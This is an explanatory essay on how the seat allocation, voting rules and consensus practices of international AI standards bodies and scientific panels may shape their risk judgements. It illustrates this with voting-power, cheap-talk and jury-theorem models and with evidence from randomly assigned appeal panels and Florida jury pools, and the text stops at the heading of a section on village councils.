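# How the membership and voting rules of international AI standards and safety bodies affect their judgements of risk

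## The bodies that judge AI risk and how their seats and votes are allocated

International bodies that deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad groups. Standards organisations write technical documents on how companies should build, test and monitor AI systems. Scientific panels collect evidence on what those systems can do and what harm they could cause, and report to governments. Both have a limited number of seats, and written rules determine who appoints the members and how they reach decisions. Companies that build AI employ many of the people who know most about it. A body that wants their knowledge may give them seats, but it then has to consider whether their membership affects its conclusions.

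### Boards, panels and committees

A governing board makes an organisation's binding decisions, such as approving a budget, a report or a finding. One example is the General Assembly of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). According to CEN-CENELEC's *Structure and governance*, it sets CEN's policy, and only the national members vote, while the European Commission and other partners attend as observers. Some boards reserve seats for particular states, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for states advanced in nuclear technology.

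An expert panel assesses evidence but cannot make rules, and its members usually sit as individuals. United Nations University (2025) compares the new UN panel on AI with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known model. It advises such panels to draw on the private sector's knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest, two aims that are in tension throughout this subject.

Technical committees draft standards that are formally voluntary, but some carry legal weight. In the European Union, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing such standards for the EU's AI Act.

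An engineer who works for a large AI developer would have a recorded vote if she sat on a governing board, and it would matter most when the count was close. On an expert panel she might have nothing binding to vote on, but she could draft the paragraph on her own speciality, and colleagues without access to her company's data might defer to her. In standards work she would probably sit in a working group, the small team that writes the text. Under the directives for ISO and IEC technical work, experts whom a country appoints to a working group act in a personal capacity (ISO/IEC, 2026). Countries cast the formal votes later, so she could write text that dozens of them vote on without having a vote herself.

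### Who sits and who votes

Six bodies matter most here. SC 42 is the AI subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 21 is its European counterpart, under CEN and CENELEC, the equivalent organisation for electrotechnical standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out JTC 21's rules. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports every year on AI's opportunities and risks outside the military field, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

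The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* defines the powers of the chair and secretariat. The EU has a scientific panel to support enforcement of the AI Act, and the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), an implementing act, governs the panel's procedure. Several governments have also linked their national AI institutes in an international network so that the institutes can compare ways of testing AI systems.

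| Body | Who may sit | Who appoints | Who votes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (technical committee) | National delegations; individual experts in working groups | National standards bodies; liaison organisations also send experts | National standards bodies, one vote per country | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against (ISO/IEC) |
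| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (technical committee) | One delegation per country; individual experts in working groups | National members of CEN and CENELEC; observer organisations also send experts | National members | In CEN, 55% of votes and 65% of population; in CENELEC, a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes (CEN-CENELEC) |
| UN scientific panel (expert panel) | 40 individuals, at most two of any nationality | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Panel members elect the co-chairs | The FAQ gives no voting rule for findings; the UN does not review or approve them (United Nations) |
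| International AI Safety Report (expert panel) | A writing group and an advisory panel | The chair has the final say on writers; the secretariat forms the advisory panel with the countries concerned | The advisory panel comments on drafts | Chair and secretariat seek consensus in disputes (UK government) |
| EU scientific panel (expert panel) | Independent experts | European Commission | Panel members | A simple majority adopts the rules of procedure, with the secretariat's agreement; those rules then govern voting (European Union) |
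| International network of government AI institutes | Government institutes | Member governments | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

It is unclear whether the network of institutes has a written voting rule. The members of the EU panel adopt their own rules of procedure. These must cover voting "through silence procedure", which usually means that a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline.

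A country may join SC 42 as a participating member, with a duty to vote, or as an observer, but every national standards body may vote on the late drafts whatever its status. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions are not counted, nor are negative votes without technical comments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of participating members at 48, a figure taken from a 2023 page. If those 48 all voted and nobody else did, 32 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but 13 votes against would defeat the draft, so in practice it would need 36 in favour, or three-quarters. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, gave 5 October 2026 as the date on which one common text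 of the rules would replace the separate supplement for joint ISO and IEC committees such as SC 42.

JTC 21 passes its drafts to CEN or CENELEC for the vote, depending on which leads the project. CEN applies two tests to the vote, one by number of countries and one by population. For standards that the European Commission has requested, it counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

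Suppose that every member votes and only Germany, France and Austria object. Among all 34 members, countries with 74% of the population are in favour, which is enough to pass the draft. Among the 29 from the Economic Area, the figure is 64.7%, just under the 65% that CEN requires. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* calls such a draft "pending". The committee discusses it and the technical board looks for agreement. If that fails, the members from the Economic Area decide by weighted vote. In SC 42, three objections among 48 votes would not have stopped a draft.

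Conversely, if the 29 approve a requested standard but the full membership does not, CEN still adopts it. The United Kingdom and Türkiye together have almost a quarter of the population in CEN's table, but they cannot block a requested standard that the 29 approve. A country's class of membership can therefore matter more than its voting weight.

None of the voting rules in the table weights votes by money, computing power or market share. CEN's weights follow population. CENELEC uses a fixed scale that runs from 29 for the largest countries, such as Germany and Türkiye, down to 3 for Malta and Iceland. There may be exceptions among other AI bodies, most likely industry consortia. Money can still matter in other ways, because somebody has to pay for the experts' time and travel, which ISO/IEC list among the costs of making a standard. Companies can also join some organisations directly. ITU,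 the UN's telecommunication agency, has more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members alongside 194 states.

### What consensus means

Technical committees make most choices without a vote. Working groups in SC 42 operate by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, and a member who keeps objecting has a right to be heard but no veto.

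In ISO/IEC, the committee's leadership decides case by case whether an objection comes from an "important part" of those interests. The chair of SC 42 has no vote but judges whether the participating members agree, and dissenters can appeal. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle whether a revised draft moves on. In Europe, the convenor who leads a working group makes the first assessment with the group's agreement, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. CEN counts national votes only afterwards. A good part of the power in these committees is therefore exercised outside the votes.

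Consensus is even looser on a scientific panel. In its *Preliminary Report* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the report smooths over disagreement, noting only that "no member endorses every point". If that criticism is right, readers cannot tell from the report which members disagreed or about what, so they cannot connect the findings to the panel's membership.

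### Five points in a risk judgement

A single judgement of risk usually involves at least five decisions. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that maintain company servers. Some members worry that such an agent might use passwords without permission.

The committee has to settle the scope first. If the members limit the standard to faults in ordinary maintenance, misuse of passwords falls outside it and nobody will estimate that danger. If they include it, they must then decide what evidence to admit. Suppose a developer offers logs from a million working sessions with 40 incidents, which is one in 25,000. A university team offers tests in which people deliberately tried to mislead the agent, and the agent overstepped once in 500 sessions. Some members distrust the tests because they seem artificial, while others distrust the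 logs because they cannot inspect them.

The committee next estimates severity, which covers both how often an incident happens and how bad it is. A member who runs servers may see a misused password as an hour's repair work, while one who investigates break-ins sees the first step of an attack. The committee then chooses an acceptable level, say one incident in 10,000 sessions. This choice depends on values as much as facts, since the committee must weigh the burden of precautions against harm to other people. Finally, the committee decides the wording. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so one word determines whether an operator must shut down an agent that exceeds the limit or is only advised to.

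Members can affect the result at any of these points, and an early choice can settle a later one. The agent comfortably meets the limit of one in 10,000 if the committee uses only the developer's logs, but exceeds it by a factor of 20 if the committee uses the university's tests. The committee might agree unanimously on the limit without noticing that the choice of evidence had already determined whether the agent would pass.

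Votes are recorded at only some of these points. Countries vote on proposals for new work, where scope first comes up, and on the finished text. Evidence is chosen and severity estimated mostly in working groups, without a count of votes. A study could therefore correctly find no link between members' interests and their recorded votes and still miss a large effect of those interests on the standard.

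### Three reasons for the same vote

Suppose the invented committee must choose between two limits, one incident in 10,000 sessions or one in 100,000. By the developer's figures, the agent meets the looser limit but fails the stricter one. Three members vote for the looser limit.

The first works for the developer and owns its shares, so she has a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that could sway her judgement. She may have voted to protect her employer, or she may have read the logs, believed them and voted as she would have without the job. The conflict exists either way, which is why bodies ask members about their ties instead of trying to judge their motives. The UN panel's members, for instance, must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations.

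The second member is a civil servant with no tie to any AI company. But for years the developers have written the first drafts, supplied the only data and paid for most of the experts who attend, and he has come to regard their view of the risk as the normal one. The committee is captured if the developers cause its decisions to keep moving away from the public interest and towards their own. Capture is a lasting pattern in a body's decisions, so one vote can neither prove it nor rule it out. It can occur even if no member has a financial tie.

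The third is a university researcher who has spent years checking whether alarming laboratory results hold up in real use, and has found that many do not. Her vote reflects that expertise. Colleagues who study deliberate attacks would give the same tests more weight, and neither side is dishonest or paid to hold its view.

The three votes look identical in the minutes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how the shareholder votes when her employer has nothing at stake, whether the committee's limits have loosened as the developers took on more of the work, or whether the researcher's view survives new data. People often skip this step and mistakenly treat industry ties, or even silence about them, as proof of influence. A Tech Policy Press commentary calls for itemised disclosure from each member of the UN panel, but states that the lack of it is not evidence of capture.

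### What would other members have said?

Measuring how membership affects a body's judgement of risk requires knowing what the body would have concluded with other members. Nobody can observe this directly, because a committee meets once on a given draft, with the members it has. Comparing bodies that have many developer employees with bodies that have few does not isolate the effect of membership, because whoever chose the members often considered what they would say.

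A minister who wants a mild report on AI risk could get one by appointing two people from AI companies and four academics who she knows think the danger is exaggerated. If a rule barred company employees, she would appoint two more academics of the same opinion, and the report would be much the same. Across many such ministers, company seats would correlate strongly with mild reports, but the cause would be the ministers' power to appoint, not the seats.

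Selection can also hide an effect. A chair who worries about industry influence might appoint a strong critic to balance each developer employee. Reports from panels with many company seats would then look no milder than other reports, even if each company member made the text milder. Selection can therefore bias the comparison in either direction, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. The UN's selection criteria include expertise, discipline, geography and gender, with "due consideration" to nominations from member states. These criteria don't show that anyone picked members for their opinions, but expertise and opinion are hard to separate, since a person who has spent a career on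 AI failures is likely to take them seriously. Membership also depends on who applies, and companies send staff to the committees whose standards will affect their products most.

Replacing one member while the same people control appointments may affect a body's judgements differently from changing its rules, for example by barring developer employees or giving each country one vote instead of a weighted one. The minister's case shows how a ban on company seats can fail to change a report when the same people still make the appointments. Evidence on the effect of either change is strongest where something unrelated to the members' views, such as a lottery, decided who sat.

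## What models of voting and information predict

In a mathematical model of a committee, the modeller decides what each member wants and knows, changes one membership or voting rule, and works out the new result. Any difference must come from that change, so models can show that a rule could matter and under what conditions. They cannot show how much it matters in SC 42 or on the UN panel, because the members in them are invented.

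### Two new votes on an accident limit

Suppose a seven-member governing board must set a limit on the yearly probability of a serious accident from an AI system that helps run a power grid. The members' preferred limits are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 5%. Each member likes a limit less the further it is from her preferred one in either direction, and the board votes on proposals two at a time, by simple majority.

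A limit of 1% beats every other limit in a two-way vote. It beats 0.5% with the votes of the members at 1, 2, 4 and 5, and it beats 2% with the votes of the members at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. This is an example of the median voter theorem. If the options lie on one line and members vote for whichever is better for them, the middle member's choice wins.

The board now gives seats to two employees of AI developers, who would accept limits of 4% and 5% respectively. The nine members' preferred limits are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5%, so the median, which sets the board's limit, rises from 1% to 2% even though no existing member has changed her mind. If the two newcomers attend as observers without a vote, the limit stays at 1%.

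The new median depends on both newcomers being on the same side of the old one and on how far away the next member is, not on how extreme the newcomers are. Had they wanted 40 and 50%, the median would still be 2%, although the average preference would have risen from 1.8 to 11.4%. If the member at 2% had preferred 1.1%, adding the two employees would have raised the limit only to 1.1%. Replacing members can have a larger effect than adding them. If the board stays at seven and the two employees take the seats of the members at 0.1 and 0.2%, the median rises to 4%.

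A two-thirds rule, like the one SC 42 applies to its participating members, favours the existing limit. With seven members, a change needs five votes, so any existing limit from 0.5% to 2% would stay in place. With nine members, a change needs six votes, and the range of limits that would stay in place becomes 1% to 4%. The newcomers' arrival would therefore lead the body to replace an existing limit of 0.5% but not one of 1%.

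The theorem assumes that members are voting on only one question. A standard usually settles scope, evidence and wording as well as a limit, so there may be no draft that beats all the others. Suppose three members rank three drafts in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Draft A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A chair who controls the order of the votes can get whichever draft she likes, so counting seats will not predict the result.

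### Voting power when votes are unequal

Some organisations give members different numbers of votes, and some proposals for a future AI body would do the same. A member's voting weight can be a poor guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote decides the outcome. The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) traces it to articles by Lionel Penrose in 1946 and John Banzhaf in 1965. According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, Banzhaf used it to argue that weighted voting on a county board in New York State was unfair.

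To calculate the index, one lists every combination of members who might vote in favour and counts how often each member's support turns a losing combination into a winning one. A member's index is its share of all these deciding votes.

Suppose a body has five members, A to E, with weights of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10, and a quota of 51. The other four members can vote in 16 combinations. A decides the outcome in the 12 where those in favour have between 11 and 50 votes. It doesn't when none of the four is in favour, when only D or only E is, or when all four are. B and C each decide in four cases: when joining A alone, A and D, A and E, or all three members other than A. D decides in two, when it joins A and E or when it joins B, C and E. E also decides in two, when it joins A and D or when it joins B, C and D.

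With the quota raised to 67, A needs at least 27 votes from the others, which it gets in eight of the 16 combinations. B decides when it joins A and one or two of the three smaller members, which makes six cases. C, D and E each decide in two cases, when joining only A and B or when joining A and the other two smaller members.

| Member | Weight | Deciding votes, quota 51 | Index | Deciding votes, quota 67 | Index |
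|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 50% | 8 | 40% |
| B | 25 | 4 | 16.7% | 6 | 30% |
| C | 15 | 4 | 16.7% | 2 | 10% |
| D | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 10% |
| E | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

The other four members have 60 votes together, so they can overrule A at a quota of 51 but not at 67. Raising the quota therefore gives A a veto, yet A's index falls from 50 to 40% because the index combines the power to get a proposal passed with the power to stop one. At the lower quota, a proposal that A supports passes in 13 of the 16 possible combinations of the other members' votes, and one that A opposes passes in one. At the higher quota, the figures are eight and zero.

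Whether A has gained depends on what happens if the board decides nothing. A's index is the same whether its government wants a strict limit on a risky system or no limit. But if the default is no limit, the higher quota hurts A when its government wants a strict limit, while a government that wants no limit can secure that outcome with the veto alone.

The fall also depends on the choice of index. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* explains the main alternative, the Shapley-Shubik index, which is based on the orders in which members could join in support. A member's index is the share of those orders in which its support turns a losing group into a winning one. For these weights, A does this in 60 of the 120 possible orders at either quota, so its Shapley-Shubik index stays at 50%.

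A member can have votes but no power to affect the outcome. Luxembourg had one vote in the early European Community, where a decision needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number. The others' votes could never add up to 11, so Luxembourg's vote never made a difference, as Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* points out.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Gelman and colleagues tested this assumption against election results in the United States and Europe and rejected it, because close results in large electorates were rarer than coin-tossing would produce. Their data come from mass elections, but the assumption could easily fail on a board too. Suppose A and B are home to large AI developers and always vote together. At a quota of 51, their 65 votes decide every outcome, and C, D and E have no power. At a quota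 of 67, A and B need just one of the other three. The index also ignores who writes the proposals and who has the evidence, which may matter more on an AI panel than the count of votes.

### What a biased expert can credibly tell a panel

In the median example, observers had no effect because nobody learned anything from them. But companies' main advantage is what they know. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a well-informed party can convey when it wants something slightly different from the person who decides. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof of one theorem, which still stands.

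Suppose a risk is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows the value. A panel chooses a response on the same scale, with 1 the strictest, and wants it to equal the risk. The panel's loss is the square of the gap between the two, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The developer's loss has the same form, except that the developer wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the risk. The developer has no vote and faces no penalty for lying, and the panel cannot check its claims. The panel knows about the developer's bias of 0.1.

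The developer cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the panel believed exact figures, a developer that knew the risk was 0.6 would report 0.5. If the panel corrected for this by adding 0.1, the developer would report 0.4, and it would offset any further correction in the same way.

A vaguer report can be honest, because a lie would then move the response too far. Let the developer say only whether the risk is below or above some cut-off c. After "below", the panel's best response is the middle of the lower range, c/2. After "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For both reports to be honest, a developer whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between them. The response it wants, c − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses on offer:

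c − 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 0.7.

The two responses are 0.35 and 0.85. A developer that knows the risk is 0.75 wants a response of 0.65. It will truthfully report that the risk is above the cut-off, because the resulting response of 0.85 is too strict by 0.2, while the response to a false report, 0.35, would be too lenient by 0.3. A cut-off of 0.5 would not work, because the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer that knows the risk is 0.55 would report that it is below the cut-off.

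For a bias of b, the same steps give c = 1/2 + 2b. At b = 0.3 the cut-off would be 1.1, which is off the scale, so the developer can convey nothing and the panel responds with 0.5 whatever it hears. This happens at any bias of 0.25 or more. Smaller biases allow reports with more ranges, because the same condition makes each range longer than the one above it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need at least 1.2 units, but the scale is only 1 unit long. At a bias of 0.05, three ranges fit, with cut-offs at about 0.53 and 0.87.

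Despite the developer's bias, the panel is not too lenient on average. It responds with 0.35 in 70% of cases and 0.85 in 30%, which averages 0.5, the same as the average risk. The bias does make its response less precise. The panel's expected loss is 0.083 with no information, 0.031 with the two-part report and zero with full information. The developer also loses, because it too would prefer a response that tracks the risk more closely. A panel that naively believed exact figures from the developer would instead always respond 0.1 too low.

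In the model, the panel can sometimes do well by letting the developer decide. If the developer's bias is 0.1, the response it sets will be wrong by 0.1 every time, from the panel's point of view, a loss of only 0.01. At a bias of 0.3, the loss would be 0.09, which is worse than deciding with no information. Handing over the decision therefore makes sense only if the panel is sure that the bias is small, and a real panel could hardly measure it.

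A panel's accuracy also depends heavily on whether it can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which claims cannot be checked from an older approach in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In the older approach, if the panel knows that a developer has test results, it can assume the worst about any that the developer withholds. Developers with low risks will then show their results, which makes silence look worse, so those with somewhat higher risks will show theirs too, until nearly all have disclosed. A right to inspect company logs could therefore improve a panel's accuracy more than removing the company's observer would.

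### Shared errors and the jury theorem

The idea that a large panel will outvote the errors of a few biased members has its mathematical basis in a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If all members have the same better-than-even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority is more reliable than one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 90% in a group of 41.

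Independence is hard to achieve. Members can vote in secret, without speaking to each other, and still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among the common causes that make votes correlated. AI panels are heavily exposed to this problem because a few developers hold much of the data on how their systems behave in use.

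Suppose that all 41 members rely on one developer's logs, and that the logs support the correct judgement 60% of the time. The panel is then right 60% of the time, no better than one member. If members rely on the logs in half of all cases and on separate evidence in the other half, the majority is right about 75% of the time, although each member alone is still right 60% of the time.

A group of less accurate members can outperform a group of experts if the members' errors are independent. Three experts who are each right 70% of the time but always err together produce a majority that is right 70% of the time. Three members who are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, produce a majority that is right slightly more often, at 72%. Kaniovski (2008) shows that adding members whose votes are positively correlated can make a group less accurate until it reaches a certain size.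 Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that very large groups can still reach the truth if the average correlation between voters fades as the group grows. A panel of 40 whose members read the same few company reports is unlikely to meet that condition.

Adding members does not help if they are, on average, more likely to be wrong than right. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that, when votes are independent, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if the members' average probability of being right is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. On some questions a whole field may be misled, for instance when AI systems behave better in tests than in use. Adding more experts from that field would then make the majority more likely to choose the wrong answer.

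Correlation also changes how strongly a unanimous vote supports a verdict. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies a court that might be captured, so that all its judges convict whatever the evidence. The same formula applies to a panel captured to have an AI system declared safe. If five members are each right 80% of the time and the panel is certainly not captured, a four-to-one vote for "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by 64, and a unanimous vote multiplies them by 1,024. If there is a 5% chance that the whole panel is captured, the unanimous vote multiplies the odds by only about 7, while the four-to-one vote still multiplies them by 64, because a captured panel never splits. This result depends on capture being complete, but a company that controls three of the five seats could win a majority vote while letting the other two members dissent.

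### Unanimity and hidden evidence

Requiring a unanimous vote to declare an AI system safe can give members a reason to vote against their own evidence of danger, so the rule may protect less against hasty decisions than it appears to. Suppose that all five members of a panel must vote "safe" for the declaration to pass. Each has run a private test that is right 80% of the time, and beforehand the system was as likely to be safe as not. If one member's test indicates danger, her vote can change the outcome only when the other four vote "safe". If they are voting according to their tests, four results then point to safety and one to danger, which makes the odds that the system is safe 64 to 1. She should therefore vote "safe" unless she thinks a false declaration of safety is more than 64 times as bad as a false alarm.

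The other members can reason in the same way, so their votes stop reflecting their tests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modelled this behaviour in criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. They found that a unanimity rule may produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may increase with the size of the jury. Under the other voting rules in their model, the probability of either error approaches zero as the jury grows.

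*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2006) shows that a unanimity rule can also undermine the obvious remedy, which is for members to tell each other their results before they vote. The paper's example is a three-person jury, but the same structure fits a three-member panel that can issue a warning only if all agree. Two demanding members want a warning only if all three private tests indicate danger. The third, more precautionary, wants one if any test does.

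If the precautionary member's test found nothing, she has a reason to report danger anyway and no reason to tell the truth. Her report can matter only if both of the others found danger. In that case she wants a warning, and they will agree to one only if she says she found danger too. If the others also found nothing, her false report does her no harm, because she can still vote against the warning.

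Majority rule removes this free veto. The precautionary member may also be unsure what the others want. If both are demanding and both found danger, a lie gets her the warning she wants. If both are precautionary and both found nothing, the same lie makes them issue a warning that none of the three would want if they knew the truth. Let q be the probability that another member is demanding, and p the probability that a test is right. According to Austen-Smith and Feddersen, she does best to be honest if

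((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p)/(p³ + (1 − p)³).

If q is 0.6, honesty is her best choice once each test is right at least 74% of the time. If q is 0.7, that threshold rises to 86%. Accurate tests help because someone whose test found nothing can then expect that the others probably found nothing too.

Their general theorem is that unanimity permits full sharing only if everyone knows that the members would always agree once they had seen all the evidence, and in such a committee every other voting rule would permit it too. It also follows that full sharing can fail under majority rule if members know each other's preferences and these differ. A conflict-of-interest rule that requires members to declare their leanings before the debate may therefore reduce what they reveal.

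This is a weak reason to abandon disclosure. A financial interest differs from a known threshold for action, and outside readers need to know about it whatever happens in the meeting. In the biased-informant model, the panel avoids a lenient average only because it knows the developer's bias. The unanimity results also assume that nobody can check members' claims. Mathis (2011) extended the model to members who can show verifiable evidence, which is how a technical committee ought to work. Members who must support their claims with test results can still withhold results, but they cannot invent a danger.

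The results apply less directly to ISO and IEC, where a lone objector has no veto, than to panels where any member can hold up a text. Members may also stay silent for reasons other than strategy. Even groups without conflict may fail to pool what they know, a possibility that hidden-profile experiments test.

### Predictions that data could refute

The models disagree about where a developer's influence would show up, which makes it possible to test them against each other.

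| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | New voting members move a limit only if they change who is in the middle, and observers do not move it | Observers shift limits as much as voters do, or more extreme newcomers cause larger shifts |
| Voting power | A new quota or new weights can change decisions while members and their views stay the same | Members whose votes can never decide win as many concessions as those whose votes can |
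| Biased informant | Reports become vaguer as interests diverge, and a panel that knows the bias is not too lenient on average | Panels that know a company's interest still underestimate its risks, on average, when better data arrive |
| Jury theorem with shared errors | Accuracy improves with the number of independent sources more than with the number of members | Larger panels are just as much more accurate when all members use the same data |
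| Strategic unanimity | Members hide or misreport evidence more often when one vote can block a decision | Members share evidence equally well under unanimity and majority rule, even when their interests differ |

Some of these tests need information that AI bodies rarely publish, such as members' views before the meeting or the evidence each member held. Laboratory experiments can provide both. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a jury-like choice under majority rule or unanimity, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well than the individual votes, so a model that is right about how members vote can still be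 wrong about what the committee decides.

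## Random assignment in courts, village councils and small groups

When membership is decided at random, panels with different members receive the same kinds of cases on average, so a consistent difference between their decisions must come from the members. The best such evidence comes from American courts and Indian village councils, which decide appeals, verdicts and where to put wells, not questions about AI.

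### Appeal judges and the colleagues they draw

Panels of three judges decide most cases in the United States federal courts of appeals by majority vote, and researchers have long treated assignment to these panels as random. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 individual votes, in areas where politics seemed likely to matter. It used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of a judge's views and classed each vote as liberal or conservative.

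Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time, and Republican appointees 38%. The party of the other two judges on the panel mattered about as much as the judge's own. Judges of either party cast liberal votes 52% of the time when they sat with two Democratic appointees, and 39% when they sat with two Republican appointees.

The environmental cases are the nearest to AI regulation, because in them companies challenged rules made by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

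| Panel | Liberal decisions, average of all areas | Industry challenges to EPA rules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 27% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% | 55% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% | 62% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 72% |

Three-judge panels with one Democratic appointee rejected industry's challenges twice as often as panels of three Republican appointees, even though the two Republican appointees on the mixed panels could always outvote the Democratic one.

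Outcomes would vary with membership even if judges ignored each other. If Republican appointees supported a certain kind of rule 40% of the time and Democratic appointees 70%, and each voted independently, the four types of panel, in the order of the table, would uphold the rule in 35, 50, 66 and 78% of cases. The individual votes are evidence that judges do influence each other. Republican appointees voted against industry 27% of the time on all-Republican panels, 50% with one Democratic colleague and 63% with two. The median voter model cannot explain that change, because it assumes that members vote for what they prefer regardless of who else is voting.

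Sunstein and colleagues offer several explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. The judge in the minority may be persuaded, may think dissenting is not worth the trouble, or may trade her vote for a more moderate opinion. She may also restrain the majority by threatening to expose a decision that departs from the law. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, also found that judges in the minority tend to go along with the majority. If minority judges trade votes for wording, their influence will appear in the text of the opinion but not in the vote count.

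In abortion and death penalty cases, the two parties' appointees voted differently, but their votes did not depend on who else was on the panel, perhaps because their convictions were firm. In criminal appeals, property claims and challenges to the powers of Congress, Sunstein and colleagues found almost no difference in how the two parties' appointees voted.

Some of those null results may reflect small samples. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) used far more data and found a party difference in criminal appeals too. The version published in 2025 covers about 640,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020. In disputes between parties of unequal power, moving from three Republican to three Democratic appointees raised the odds of a decision for the weaker side by 55%. If a panel of three Republican appointees sided with the weaker party in 20%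 of cases, for example, a panel of three Democratic appointees would do so in about 28%. The difference also appeared in routine cases without a published opinion, where Sunstein and colleagues had expected little or none. Cohen takes no view on which judges were right, and the data could not settle that.

The main weakness of these studies is that assignment may not be truly random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, compared more than 10,000 actual panels from 2008 to 2013 with over a billion simulated at random. In several courts the partisan balance of panels differed from what chance would produce, and they were about 97% confident that luck alone did not explain the overall pattern. They do not suspect deliberate manipulation, because whoever draws up the calendar has to allow for holidays, workloads and the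 preferences of semi-retired judges.

Cohen regards such departures from random assignment as small and unrelated to what researchers measure, while Chilton and Levy advise researchers to rethink the assumption that assignment is random. The dispute may matter less than it seems to, because a court could mix its judges unevenly and still assign cases without regard to their content. Comparisons between panels would then still be valid. They would not be valid if certain judges also tended to get certain cases. Holiday schedules seem unlikely to explain the largest gaps, such as the one in the EPA cases.

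### Jury pools in Florida

Lawyers help to choose American juries, so jurors are not a random sample. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, avoided this problem by studying the pool from which the lawyers choose. Officials draw each day's pool at random from a list based on driving licences, so chance determines whether it includes any black residents, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2014). The study covered more than 700 felony cases in two counties between 2000 and 2010, with pools of about 27 people and juries of six, according to Queen Mary University of London's *All white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants*.

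Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, but the gap disappeared when the pool had at least one black member.

That person may never have served on the jury. Part of the effect could come from how lawyers use their challenges, since a lawyer who uses one to remove a black candidate has one fewer to use on other candidates. The result therefore reflects who was available for selection and does not isolate the effect of what a black juror says or does in the jury room. It also comes from only two counties.

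Anwar and colleagues report that the racial makeup of the jury pool affected verdicts much more than a simple correlation between verdicts and the race of the seated jurors would suggest, because jury selection had hidden much of the effect. This is the most useful finding for studying AI panels, because a chair who balances company members with critics could hide the effect of membership in the same way.

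### A reserved seat at the head of a village council

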